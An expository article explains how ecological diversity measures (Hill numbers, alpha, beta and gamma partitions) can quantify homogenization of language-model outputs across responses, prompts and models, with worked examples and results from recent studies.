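# Using ecological diversity partitioning to measure homogenization within and across AI models

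## Where variety in AI outputs can sit

Diversity partitioning is a method from ecology that splits the variety of a whole region into the variety within a typical site and the difference between sites. Ecologists have used it since 1960, mostly on plants and animals, but the arithmetic also works for things that aren't alive. Researchers have recently applied it to text from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They are studying homogenization, a loss of variety in what the models write, within one model or across several. This loss has to be measured against a stated comparison, such as a group of human writers, an older model or a set of web pages.

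### Models, prompts and responses

Most studies of the question start from the same kind of table, in which each row is a model, each column is a prompt (the request a user types), and each cell holds many responses from that model to that prompt, each generated from a fresh start. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported on 25 models and 100 prompts with 50 responses per cell, for a total of 125,000. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and 12 prompts of the form "Write a metaphor about time" (or love, food or the Internet), also with 50 responses per cell, for a total of 9,000. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used 23 models and 390 prompts in 13 languages, for a total of 448,500 responses.

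A model can give 50 different responses to one prompt because its text comes from sampling. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. If the model's raw score for token *i* is *zᵢ*, the probability of drawing that token is proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*). At *T* = 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. When *T* is close to zero, it draws the most likely token nearly every time, and when *T* is above 1, it draws unlikely tokens more often than at *T* = 1.

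All three studies sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The top-p setting means that the software draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. For their six Anthropic models, however, Schaeffer and colleagues set only temperature, because Anthropic advises against setting both. So even in a careful study, the rows of the table are not all produced in quite the same way, and any diversity figure describes a model at particular settings.

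Variety can appear in three places in such a table. One model, asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, might compare it to a river, a thief, a sculptor and a candle. This is variety inside a cell, or within-prompt variety. Another model might always give a river for "time" and a garden for "friendship". Its cells then contain no variety, but its row does, from prompt to prompt. Or one model might always compare time to a river while another always compares it to a thief, in which case the variety runs down the column, between models. The variety of all the responses taken together is the pooled variety, and all three sources contribute to it.

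The example assumes that somebody has decided which responses count as the same. "Time is a river" and "time is a stream that carries us off" are presumably one kind of answer, though a stricter reader could split them. In the ecological analogy, a response is an individual plant and a kind of answer is a species. Tuomisto (2017), in *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity*, points out that diversity is defined for any dataset whose entities somebody has sorted into types. Language researchers have been slow to spell out their types. Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, reviewed 269 relevant papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title and found researchers using one name for different measures and different names for the same measure.

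### Two forests

The ecological terms come from Robert Whittaker, an American ecologist who sampled plants at 470 sites in the Siskiyou Mountains of Oregon and California between 1949 and 1951. Whittaker's monograph on the region appeared in 1960 and distinguished three levels of diversity, which Jurasinski, Retzer and Beierkuhnlein (2008), in *Inventory, differentiation, and proportional diversity*, quote in the original wording. Alpha diversity is the "richness in species of a particular stand or community". Gamma diversity is the "species diversity of a number of community samples", that is, of the sites taken together. Beta diversity is the "extent of change of community composition" from site to site, and in its simplest form it is a ratio:

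beta = gamma / alpha

If an average site has 20 species and the whole region has 60, beta is 3, meaning the region has as many species as three average sites with no species in common. Beta ranges from 1, when all sites have the same species, to the number of sites, when no two sites share a species.

Two imaginary forests, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe in an appendix for machine-learning readers, illustrate why the levels should be kept apart. Both forests have the same number of trees and the same 50 species. In the first, every 10 × 10 plot contains all 50 species in roughly equal numbers. In the second, every plot contains a single species, and different plots contain different ones. Suppose each forest has 50 plots, and the second has one plot per species. Pooling all the trees in either forest gives 50 equally common species, so gamma is 50 for both. But alpha, the diversity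 within plots, is 50 in the first forest and 1 in the second, while beta, the diversity between plots, is 1 in the first and 50 in the second.

For AI outputs, the plots are models, all answering the same prompt. Alpha is how varied a typical model's own responses are, and beta is how much the models differ from one another. Each can be low or high, which gives four combinations.

| | Models give similar answers (low beta) | Models give different answers (high beta) |
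|---|---|---|
| **Each model repeats itself (low alpha)** | Every model offers the river, nearly every time. Pooled variety is low. | One model always offers the river, another the thief, another the candle. Pooled variety comes almost entirely from switching models. |
| **Each model is varied (high alpha)** | Every model ranges over the same stock of metaphors. Pooled variety is barely above that of one model. | Every model ranges over a stock of its own. Pooled variety is far above that of any one model. |

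Schaeffer and colleagues call the top-left combination the "hivemind", after Jiang and colleagues' claim that current models both repeat themselves and resemble each other.

A single pooled score cannot distinguish most of these cases. Suppose that ten models answer one prompt and their pooled answers contain ten equally common kinds. Every model might give all ten kinds (alpha 10, beta 1), or each might give only one, different from all the others (alpha 1, beta 10). Or five models might share one set of five kinds while the other five models share the remaining five (alpha 5, beta 2). In the first case, a user loses no variety by staying with one model, and adding an eleventh model of the same sort would bring in nothing new. In the second, asking the same model again would produce no new kind of answer.

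Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that total diversity alone is "not diagnostic". This is right for middling values but too strong for values close to 1. Neither alpha nor beta can fall below 1, so when total diversity is close to 1, both must be low, and the hivemind is the only possible combination. Real pools rarely have total diversity that low.

### Prompts are plots too

So far the prompt has stayed fixed. Pooling responses to many prompts makes a second and larger confusion possible, because differences between prompts can be mistaken for variety in the answers to each one. Suppose a model has exactly one stock answer for each of 100 prompts. Its pooled responses contain 100 kinds of answer and so look diverse, yet everyone who asks the same question gets the same text.

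Most variety between prompts shows only that the model answered the question. A researcher looking for homogenization therefore has to remove this variety first, usually by calculating everything one prompt at a time and averaging afterwards. Schaeffer and colleagues do this with their 12 topics. Davey and colleagues' plots show what happens without this step. Each plot combines the responses to 30 prompts in one language, and the human and model answers cover much the same region, although the models' answers clump more. Davey and colleagues warn that the plots don't show the gap they found when testing within single prompts.

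Tuomisto points out that one dataset can be subdivided in many ways, each with its own alpha and beta, so "beta" needs a label. If the plots are models, beta is cross-model variety, or model beta, which is the effective number of distinct models, judged by their answers to the same prompt. If the plots are prompts, beta is between-prompt variety, or prompt beta, which is the effective number of distinct sets of answers the prompts draw out. Alpha is then within-prompt variety, averaged over models and prompts, and gamma is the variety of all the answers pooled together.

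Tuomisto counts more than 30 phenomena that have been called beta diversity, and Jurasinski and colleagues open with an anonymous reviewer's complaint that no two ecologists can agree on what it is. They sort measures of beta diversity into two groups. One group compares totals at two scales, as the ratio gamma/alpha does. The other compares pairs of sites by how much their species overlap. Ecologists use the pairwise kind more. So do people who study language models, though they usually compare outputs without sorting them into species.

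### Closeness instead of counting

Sorting thousands of responses into kinds is laborious, and two readers may sort them differently. The common shortcut is an embedding. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its training has arranged things so that texts of similar meaning get vectors that lie close together. The usual gauge of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

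cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To score one cell of the table, a researcher averages the cosines for every pair of responses in it (50 responses make 1,225 pairs). To compare two models on a prompt, the researcher averages the cosines for all 2,500 pairs that contain one response from each model.

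Davey and colleagues measured similarity both within and across models. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for responses from two different models and 0.657 for answers by two different people. So asking a different model adds more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking a different person.

The fair comparison is between different models (0.750) and different humans (0.657). Setting 0.857 against the human figure compares one model with about three separate authors per prompt, because nobody can resample a person. Davey and colleagues also defend this second comparison, arguing that most people hear from many humans but consult the same model. That is a reasonable point about influence, but it does not show that the model is more repetitive than any one person would be, which remains unmeasured.

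Changing the prompt changes the responses far more than changing the model does. When Jiang and colleagues paired responses at random from their whole pool, the similarities were between 0.1 and 0.2. They used the same embedding model but a different set of prompts. Averaging over the whole table without separating the columns would let the differences between prompts obscure the others.

Cosine scores have drawbacks that counts do not. An average of 0.750 does not show how many kinds of answer there are. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a pool with one dominant metaphor and a minority of different ones can have the same average as a pool of mild rewordings. Garbled text also scores as diverse. In the study by Davey and colleagues, the smallest models looked highly varied in Japanese and Basque because their output had broken down into incoherent strings.

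### Why it matters where the variety went

One worry is that AI may make public expression more uniform. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers at a conference on human–computer interaction, reviews several experiments on writing with AI. Padmakumar and He found that essays by different people became less diverse when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but also more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model converged as a group, even though each felt more productive. In the forest comparison, with people as the plots, these are mainly losses of beta diversity. Ecologists likewise call a landscape homogenized when its communities have grown alike. A writer who looks only at their own work cannot notice this change. *How LLMs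 Distort Our Written Language* (2026) extends the concern to style and suggests that mass use of writing assistants may gradually narrow the range in which people communicate. This forecast is plausible, but the experiments behind it are much smaller in scale.

Variety can also sit in the claims that models make. If people get most of their information through a few models, and those models repeat a narrow set of claims, other claims may drop out of circulation, which some scholars call knowledge collapse. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested for this with 27 models and 155 topics, counting claims with the same meaning as one "species". Newer models mostly produced more varied claims than older ones, but every model produced less variety than an ordinary web search.

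More variety is not always better. If a model gives fifty identical correct answers to a factual question, that is a success. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that the value of variety depends on the task, and gives the example of a person asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The answers should agree on drug interactions and on refusing dangerous doses, but should cover a wide range of possible treatments.

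Identical wrong answers are a problem, particularly when some of them come from the system that was supposed to catch the mistake. Developers increasingly have AI models check the work of other AI models. This oversight depends on the checker noticing what the first model missed, so it weakens if the two have correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same items more often than their error rates alone would predict. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not bring true diversity when the models share training and alignment methods. However, their evidence comes from open-ended requests, such as metaphors, mottos and product blurbs, which have no right answer.

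Three questions need answers before we can use a diversity score to assess that danger. The first is whether the arithmetic can separate the variety due to resampling, prompts and models into parts that don't overlap. The second is whether embedding scores, which take less work to compute, give the same split as counting kinds of answer. The third is which of these measures, if any, bears on oversight, since two models could disagree about every metaphor for time and still overlook the same bug in a piece of code.

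## Hill numbers and the effective number of kinds of answer

The two imaginary forests were easy to compare because all their species were equally common, but a language model's answers are rarely spread so evenly. Suppose model A, asked many times for a metaphor about time, gives a river in 80% of its responses, a thief in 10%, and a sculptor and a candle in 5% each. It has four kinds of answer, but most users will only ever see the river, so a fair measure of its variety would fall between one and four.

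An effective number falls in between. It is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same diversity as the uneven mix. Ecologists took a long time to agree on how to calculate it. Estève and colleagues recount that the field accumulated dozens of diversity indices, and that Stuart Hurlbert dismissed species diversity as a "nonconcept" as early as 1971. A consensus has since grown around a family of effective numbers that Mark Hill introduced in 1973.

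### One formula, many orders

If kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the responses, the Hill number of order *q* is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where the sum runs over every kind that occurs. The researcher chooses the order *q*, which is normally zero or more. Raising a share to a higher power shrinks small shares faster than large ones, so rare kinds matter less as *q* rises. The outer exponent turns the sum back into a number of kinds. With *n* equally common kinds, each share is 1/*n*, the sum is *n*^(1 − *q*), and the exponent brings this back to *n*, whatever the order.

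Four orders have simple readings:

- At *q* = 0, every term in the sum is 1, so the Hill number is just the number of kinds. Ecologists call this richness.
- At *q* = 1, the outer exponent would mean dividing by zero, but the formula approaches a definite value as *q* approaches 1. That value is exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*), the exponential of Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the next draw is.
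- At *q* = 2, the Hill number is 1/Σ *pᵢ*². The sum Σ *pᵢ*² is the probability that two random responses are of the same kind.
- As *q* goes to infinity, the Hill number approaches 1 divided by the share of the most common kind. No other kind affects it.

Now take a model B that offers a river, a thief and a garden equally often.

| Order | Model A (80%, 10%, 5%, 5%) | Model B (three equal shares) |
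|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 | 4 | 3 |
| *q* = 1 | 2.03 | 3 |
| *q* = 2 | 1.53 | 3 |
| *q* = ∞ | 1.25 | 3 |

Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, explains every Hill number as an average of the kinds' rarities, weighted by their shares, where the rarity of a kind is 1/*pᵢ*. The order *q* determines the type of average. In model A, the river has a rarity of 1.25, the thief 10, and the sculptor and the candle 20 each. Order 0 is the arithmetic mean: 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 4. Order 1 is the geometric mean and order 2 the harmonic mean, both of which give less weight to very large values. At order infinity, the Hill number equals the smallest rarity, 1.25.

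Model A produces more kinds of answer than model B (4 versus 3), but model B has much more variety at order 1 and above. The ranking switches at about *q* = 0.38. The right order depends on what the variety is for. Order 2 suits the worry that two people asking the same question will get the same kind of metaphor, because it is based on the chance of a match, which is 65.5% with model A and 33.3% with model B. A poet who plans to request a hundred metaphors and keep the strangest might prefer model A, because its rare kinds will eventually appear. Low orders also suit worries about knowledge collapse, because they give rare claims more weight.

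### Why not just use entropy?

Ecologists have often reported Shannon entropy without taking its exponential. They also often use the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ *pᵢ*², which is the chance that two random responses differ in kind. Entropy ranks models exactly as the Hill number of order 1 does, and the Gini–Simpson index ranks them as the Hill number of order 2 does. But both indices can mislead when used to measure how much variety a change has added or removed.

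If two equally diverse models have no kinds of answer in common, a pool of equal numbers of responses from each should be twice as diverse as either model. This requirement is called the replication principle, and Hill numbers meet it at every order. Pooling halves every share, which multiplies each model's sum by (1/2)^*q*. Adding the two sums gives 2^(1 − *q*) times the original sum for one model, and the outer exponent, 1/(1 − *q*), turns that factor into 2.

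Entropy fails the test because pooling adds ln 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the starting value. Pooling two models with model A's shares raises entropy from 0.71 to 1.40, nearly doubling it. With model B's shares, entropy rises from 1.10 to 1.79, a gain of 63%. The Gini–Simpson index does worse because it can never exceed 1. Halving the number of equally common kinds from 200 to 100 lowers it only from 0.995 to 0.99.

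Leinster illustrates the problem with a lawsuit, adapted from the ecologist Lou Jost. An oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on 8 of 16 equal islands. Each island has a diversity of 4 and shares no species with the others, so the total diversity would fall from 64 to 32. Using entropy, the company's lawyers can argue that log 32/log 64, or 83%, of the diversity will survive. But the 8 islands to be destroyed also have a combined entropy of log 32, so the environmentalists' lawyers can argue that 83% of the diversity will be lost. Hill numbers give the sensible answer of 50%.

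The same mistake is easy to make with language models. If human answers to a prompt have an effective number of 100 and a model's answers have 20% less entropy, the model's effective number is about 40, so its answers have about 60% less variety, not 20% less. Entropy works well as a measure of uncertainty, but it needs to be converted to an effective number before anyone takes ratios or percentages. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) explains Jost's 2006 argument that an entropy is not itself a diversity but can be converted into one with a formula.

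### What singles out Hill numbers

Plenty of other formulas would give 3 for three equally common kinds. Leinster proves that Hill numbers are nevertheless the only option for anyone who accepts six conditions. The theorem covers every measure that assigns a positive number to a list of shares:

1. The order of the list makes no difference.
2. Dropping a kind with a share of zero makes no difference.
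3. Small changes to the shares of the kinds present produce only small changes in the result.
4. A single kind on its own scores 1.
5. The replication principle holds.
6. Take several groups with no kinds in common, and replace each with a group of the same size that is at least as diverse, still without overlap. The diversity of the whole must not fall.

Any measure that meets all six is a Hill number of some order. The order can be negative, in which case the score can exceed the number of kinds. At *q* = −1, model A, which has only four kinds, would score 7.2. Leinster rules out negative orders by also requiring that no mix of *n* kinds scores higher than an even mix of them, which leaves orders of zero and above.

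The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the replication principle. For example, 1 + entropy meets the other five conditions and fails only that one. Someone who has no interest in doubling or halving could therefore reject the conclusion without contradiction. But most claims about homogenization are about how much variety has been lost, and the principle is hard to give up for those claims.

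The theorem leaves the choice of *q* open. It also assumes that only the shares matter, so ten species of larch count as much as ten very different tree species (a later section deals with similarity between kinds). And it assumes that the shares are known exactly, when in practice researchers estimate them from a sample.

Scientists in other fields have arrived at the same formulas independently. Political scientists use them to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament. In genetics, O'Connor and Sella recently proposed four measures of how many gene variants contribute to a trait. *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (Morrison, 2026) shows that these seemingly unrelated measures are the Hill numbers of orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity.

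### Diversity profiles

If the ranking depends on *q*, a researcher can, deliberately or not, pick the order that gives the desired result. The usual remedy is a diversity profile, a graph of the Hill number against *q*. The profile is flat when all kinds are equally common and slopes downwards otherwise. A steep initial drop means that many kinds are rare. In one of Morrison's examples, a trait has 10,000 contributing variants, one of which accounts for 99% of the variation, and the profile falls from 10,000 at order 0 to 1.16 at order 1. Leinster's profile of the great apes starts at eight species and drops almost at once to about one, because more than 99.9% of great apes are human.

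When one model's profile lies above another's at every order *q*, the first model is more diverse by any Hill number. When the profiles cross, as they do for models A and B, calling one "more diverse" is meaningful only at a stated order. Crossings are common in real data. Leinster examined published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf and found that the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites.

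Profiles are still unusual in research on AI outputs. Estève and colleagues found that language researchers rarely justify their choice of diversity measure. Wright and colleagues, in their comparison of models with web search, used the Hill number of order 1, so their ranking might not hold at other orders. Liu and colleagues did compute profiles, for OpenAI's image systems. They asked each model for "an image of Vienna" 30 times and treated the landmarks as species. The same few landmarks kept appearing. Some older models produced more varied but worse images than newer ones.

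### GPT-2 trained on its own output

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, shows how much the choice of order can matter. When a language model is trained on its own output over several generations, its text can lose both quality and variety, which is a form of homogenization within one model. Srivastava asked whether Hill numbers of different orders show the same loss of variety.

The main experiment used GPT-2, a small English model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. In each of nine generations, the current model wrote a body of text and then trained on it. Srivastava tested 20 combinations of temperature and top-p for generating the training text, with five repeats of each. To keep the comparison fair, every model then produced a separate sample for measurement at the same settings (temperature 1, top-p 0.95). The "species" are distinct words, so the study measures vocabulary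 rather than kinds of answer.

Srivastava reports Rényi entropies, which are the base-2 logarithms of the Hill numbers, so a gain of one bit means the corresponding Hill number has doubled. The entropy of order 2 is also called collision entropy, and that of order infinity is called min-entropy. The table gives the change after nine generations when the training text came from the model's full distribution, with no top-p cut-off. The last column gives perplexity on a human-written novel, relative to its starting value, as a check on quality. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so higher is worse.

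| Training temperature | Order 0 (bits) | Order 1 (bits) | Order 2 (bits) | Order ∞ (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −4.35 | −3.39 | −1.50 | −0.59 | 11.6× |
| 0.90 | −2.91 | −2.26 | −0.89 | −0.23 | 7.8× |
| 1.00 | −0.81 | +0.08 | +0.94 | +0.93 | 3.8× |
| 1.10 | +0.88 | +3.14 | +4.87 | +4.16 | 8.1× |

Diversity of every order falls at low temperatures and rises at high temperatures. Min-entropy switches from loss to gain at a temperature of about 0.93, collision entropy at 0.96, Shannon entropy at 1.00 and the number of distinct words at 1.04. Within that range, whether the model became less diverse depends on the order.

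Plain sampling at temperature 1 falls inside the range. The samples in the table differ in length, so Srivastava repeated the comparison on the first 13,000 words of each. The ninth-generation model's richness, the number of distinct words it used, was 24% lower than the original's. Its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, though, which means its order-2 Hill number nearly doubled.

The whole rise in collision entropy comes from a decline in the ten most common words in the original output, all of them function words such as articles and prepositions. The share of "the", for example, fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%. With the 50 most common words removed, all four entropies fall. So the model lost rare words and also used common function words less, which may just mean that its grammar was getting worse. Few people would call that a gain in diversity, though it raises the order-2 measure.

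The pattern held when the five repeats were resampled, and it appeared again in five new ones. Min-entropy also turned before richness in a larger model, OLMo-2 (about 1.5 billion parameters), and in German and Hindi versions of GPT-2, although the Hindi result relies on interpolating between measured temperatures. The temperatures at which this happens differ between setups, and for GPT-2 with a lighter training method, the whole range lies below 1. All of these models are very small by current standards and were trained on literary text, so the study is weak evidence of what would happen in a current frontier model.

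The amount of text and the unit of counting, neither of which depends on the model, can also reverse the result. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the ninth-generation model had more distinct words than the original, and the loss appeared in all five repeats only in samples of 8,000 words or more. When Srivastava counted three-word phrases instead of single words, min-entropy at temperature 1 fell by 0.83 bits, because the model had begun to repeat stock phrases.

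The sign of an entropy change was also a poor guide to quality. Training GPT-2 on human text produced the same split, with fewer distinct words and higher min-entropy, but perplexity on the held-out novel improved to 0.60 times its starting value. The sign can mislead even when the orders agree. After training at temperature 1.5, all four entropies were well above their starting values, but perplexity was 110 times worse. The size of an entropy loss can mislead too. With top-p at 0.60, raising the training temperature from 1.00 to 1.18 made collision entropy fall less, which looks like a partial recovery, but perplexity went from 11.6 to 37.3 times its starting value. Perplexity is itself a limited measure of quality because it only measures how well a model predicts particular books, and the study included no human judgments of the text.

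Srivastava recommends reporting several orders, stating the sample size and the unit of counting, and measuring quality separately. In *Evaluating the diversity of AI-generated content with diversity profiles*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) also independently recommend profiles, computed across both orders and scales.

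## Splitting variety between responses, prompts and models

A Hill number measures the variety in a single pool of answers. Dividing that variety among its sources requires a rule that relates the pool's Hill number to those of its parts. The replication principle nearly provides one, because when models are equally diverse and share no answers, dividing the pooled Hill number by that of a single model gives the number of distinct models.

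### The multiplicative partition

Whittaker's ratio, beta = gamma/alpha, leaves open how to average the models when some are more varied than others. Jost (2007), in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, worked the answer out from the case of no overlap. Suppose *N* models each answer one prompt the same number of times, and no kind of answer comes from more than one model. Let *Sⱼ* stand for Σ *pᵢ*^*q*, the sum inside the Hill number, for model *j*. Pooling divides every share by *N*, so the sum for the pool is

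*N*^(−*q*) × (*S₁* + … + *S_N*) = *N*^(1 − *q*) × (mean of the *Sⱼ*)

The outer exponent, 1/(1 − *q*), turns this into

gamma = *N* × (mean of the *Sⱼ*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The first factor is the number of distinct models, so the second must be alpha. Jost's partition uses the same definition of alpha when the models do overlap, and beta is gamma divided by alpha. As *q* approaches 1, alpha approaches the exponential of the models' average entropy.

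Models A and B from the previous section can serve as a test. One produces mostly rivers, and the other produces an even mix of three kinds. A pool with equal numbers of responses from each contains 56.7% rivers, 21.7% thieves, 16.7% gardens, 2.5% sculptors and 2.5% candles.

| Order | Alpha | Gamma | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 1.43 |
| *q* = 1 | 2.47 | 3.12 | 1.26 |
| *q* = 2 | 2.02 | 2.52 | 1.24 |

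At order 1, the pair amounts to about one and a quarter distinct models. The river and the thief, which both models use, make up most of the pool. Beta is larger at order 0 because the rare sculptor and candle then count as much as the river.

With equal numbers of responses, beta still runs from 1, for identical models, to *N*, for models with nothing in common. Above order 0, identical models must produce the same kinds of response in the same proportions. A beta of 5 is closer to its maximum in a study of 15 models than in one of 25, but calculating (beta − 1)/(*N* − 1) puts both studies on a scale from 0 to 1. Small samples push beta upwards even when the models are identical, a problem the next section addresses.

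Jost wanted alpha and beta to be independent, so that the variety within a typical model would not limit how much the models differ. The older way of splitting diversity lacks this property.

### Adding instead of multiplying

In *Statistics and partitioning of species diversity, and similarity among multiple communities*, Lande (1996) defined beta as gamma − alpha, the diversity of the pooled communities minus the average diversity of the separate communities. This difference is never negative for richness, Shannon entropy or the Gini–Simpson index. For the Gini–Simpson index, the calculation corresponds to an analysis of variance, which divides variation among its sources. Lande also proposed the share of total diversity that lies within communities as a natural measure of how similar the communities are.

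That last step goes wrong when diversity is high. As an example, the table uses Lande's method to split the Gini–Simpson index for two models that have no kinds of answer in common and that each produce the same number of equally common kinds.

| Kinds per model | Within models | Pooled | Difference | Share within models | Multiplicative beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 2 |
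| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 67% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 2 |

The two models give no answers of the same kind in any row. Yet Lande's measure of similarity rises from 0% to 99.5%, because the index cannot exceed 1 and a high value within models leaves almost no room for a difference between them. Someone who used it to study homogenization would conclude that the models are most alike on the open-ended prompts that draw the widest range of answers.

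Entropy avoids this problem. The difference between pooled and average entropy is ln 2 in every row, and its exponential is 2, the correct number of models. So for entropy, the additive and multiplicative partitions are equivalent and differ only in scale. The problem returns if the entropies are divided instead of subtracted, since with 100 kinds per model, 87% of the entropy lies within models.

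We can also subtract the effective numbers. Gamma minus alpha is the number of kinds a user gains from having access to both models instead of one. This gain is 100 kinds in the last row, where gamma is 200 and alpha is 100, and one kind in the first row. It may matter to someone collecting ideas, but it depends on both the variety within each model and the contrast between them.

Newman and Peres-Neto argue in *From metrics to meaning* that choosing between addition and multiplication is partly a value judgment. In their view, the additive partition treats diversity as a sum of local contributions, and the multiplicative one treats it as a relationship among communities. That seems right for the choice between a gain of 100 kinds and a ratio of 2, but a similarity of 99.5% between models with nothing in common is harder to defend as a difference in values. The hivemind claim is about how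 models relate to one another, which is a reason to use the ratio.

The additive version is not misleading when there is little variety within plots. Srivastava applied it to the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 200 short passages from four books as the plots. At a temperature of 0.1, two tokens drawn after the same passage matched with an average probability of 0.90. Pooling the passages lowered the probability of a match by 0.88, to about 0.02. In effective numbers of order 2, the model had about 1.1 possible next tokens after a given passage and about 50 over all passages, so beta was about 46. A model can be almost deterministic at every point in a text and still use a wide vocabulary, because the passages differ.

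### Three factors at order 1

Srivastava's plots were contexts, and the plots in most studies of the hivemind are models. A table of models and prompts has both kinds at once. At order 1, entropy makes it possible to separate them exactly. If every cell of the table has equal weight, then

H(answer) = H(answer | prompt, model) + I(answer; model | prompt) + I(answer; prompt)

Here H(answer) is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The vertical bar means "given", so H(answer | prompt, model) is the uncertainty that remains about the answer when both the prompt and the model are known, which is the average entropy of the cells. The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

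I(answer; prompt) = H(answer) − H(answer | prompt)

I(answer; model | prompt) = H(answer | prompt) − H(answer | prompt, model)

Substituting these two lines into the first equation cancels everything on the right except H(answer), so the three parts add up to the whole with no overlap. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product of effective numbers:

gamma = alpha × model beta × prompt beta

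Alpha is the exponential of the first term and measures within-prompt variety. The second term gives model beta, which lies between 1 and the number of models, and the third gives prompt beta, which lies between 1 and the number of prompts.

Mutual information is symmetric, so model beta also measures how well the kind of answer identifies the model that wrote it. For a given prompt, the kind of answer identifies the model with certainty if model beta equals the number of models, and gives no information about the model if model beta is 1. Over several prompts, model beta is the geometric mean of the values for each prompt. For example, two models that give identical kinds of answers on one prompt (beta 1) and share none on another (beta 2) have a model beta of √2, or about 1.41.

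In a simple example of the formula, two models both answer prompt 1 with *a* or *b* and prompt 2 with *c* or *d*, giving each of the two possible answers half the time.

- Each cell contains two equally common kinds, so its entropy is ln 2 and alpha is 2.
- Pooling the two models on either prompt still gives two equally common kinds. Knowing the model therefore tells us nothing more, and model beta is 1.
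- All the answers together contain four equally common kinds, with an entropy of ln 4. Learning the prompt cuts this to ln 2, so the mutual information is ln 2 and prompt beta is 2.

The product is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, which matches the four kinds in the pool. Suppose instead that the first model always answers *a* to the first prompt and *c* to the second, while the second model always answers *b* and *d*. The pool is the same, but the models, which were interchangeable in the first example, now never agree, and the split becomes 1 × 2 × 2.

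### Prompts and models are crossed

The formula first removes the prompts' contribution from the total variety and then measures the models' contribution within each prompt, but the mathematics does not require that order.

Ecologists often have no choice about the order in which they pool their data, because their plots are nested. PRIMER-e's *Tees Bay macrofauna*, a worked example from a maker of statistics software for ecologists, describes a survey of animals on the seabed off northeast England. The surveyors sampled the same eight sites, two in each of four areas, every September from 1973 to 1996. Each site belongs to only one area, so sites are nested in areas, and the natural order is site, then area, then the whole bay. Standard software follows such hierarchies, as Sólymos explains in *adipart*, the manual page for one widely used function. But the surveyors sampled every site in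 every year, so sites and years are crossed, and a researcher could first pool either the years at each site or the sites in each year.

Prompts and models are crossed in the same way, since every model answers every prompt. The smallest example that shows the consequences has two models, two prompts and two kinds of answer:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | *a* | *b* |
| **Model B** | *b* | *a* |

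Every cell contains a single kind, so alpha is 1. The whole pool is half *a* and half *b*, so gamma is 2. The remaining factor of 2 has to come from the models, the prompts or both.

In this example, the order of pooling determines whether all the variety is attributed to models or to prompts. Pooling over models first gives each prompt the same equal mix of *a* and *b*. This mix is twice as diverse as a single cell, so model beta is 2. Pooling the two prompts then adds no diversity, so prompt beta is 1. Pooling over prompts first gives each model the same equal mix. The doubling then comes from the prompts, so prompt beta is 2 and model beta is 1.

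The second route corresponds to a different equation:

H(answer) = H(answer | prompt, model) + I(answer; prompt | model) + I(answer; model)

Whichever factor gets pooled first also collects the interaction, meaning the variety that depends on the particular combination of model and prompt. The size of the interaction is the gap between the two estimates for the same factor:

interaction = I(answer; model | prompt) − I(answer; model)

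When every model answers every prompt equally often, the gap cannot be negative and is the same size whether we calculate it for models or for prompts. In the example, the gap is ln 2, which is the total entropy. Splitting the example's diversity into four factors, for models alone, prompts alone, their interaction and alpha, would give 1 × 1 × 2 × 1.

In ecology, the factors corresponding to prompts and models are usually time and place. *An operational, additive framework for species diversity partitioning and beta-diversity analysis* expresses the additive partition as a linear model, so standard routines for splitting variance can handle the factors. *Decomposing changes in phylogenetic and functional diversity over space and time* develops a multiplicative partition for crossed dimensions. It gives guidelines for interpreting the two betas and their interaction, and compares the results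 with those of the nested method.

The order makes no difference if no two prompts share a kind of answer. Anyone who knows the kind of answer then also knows the prompt, so the prompt adds no further information about the model. This was true of the clean case with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and of any study that sorts the responses to each prompt into a new set of kinds. Prompt beta then equals the number of prompts, whatever the models do, so it is not worth reporting.

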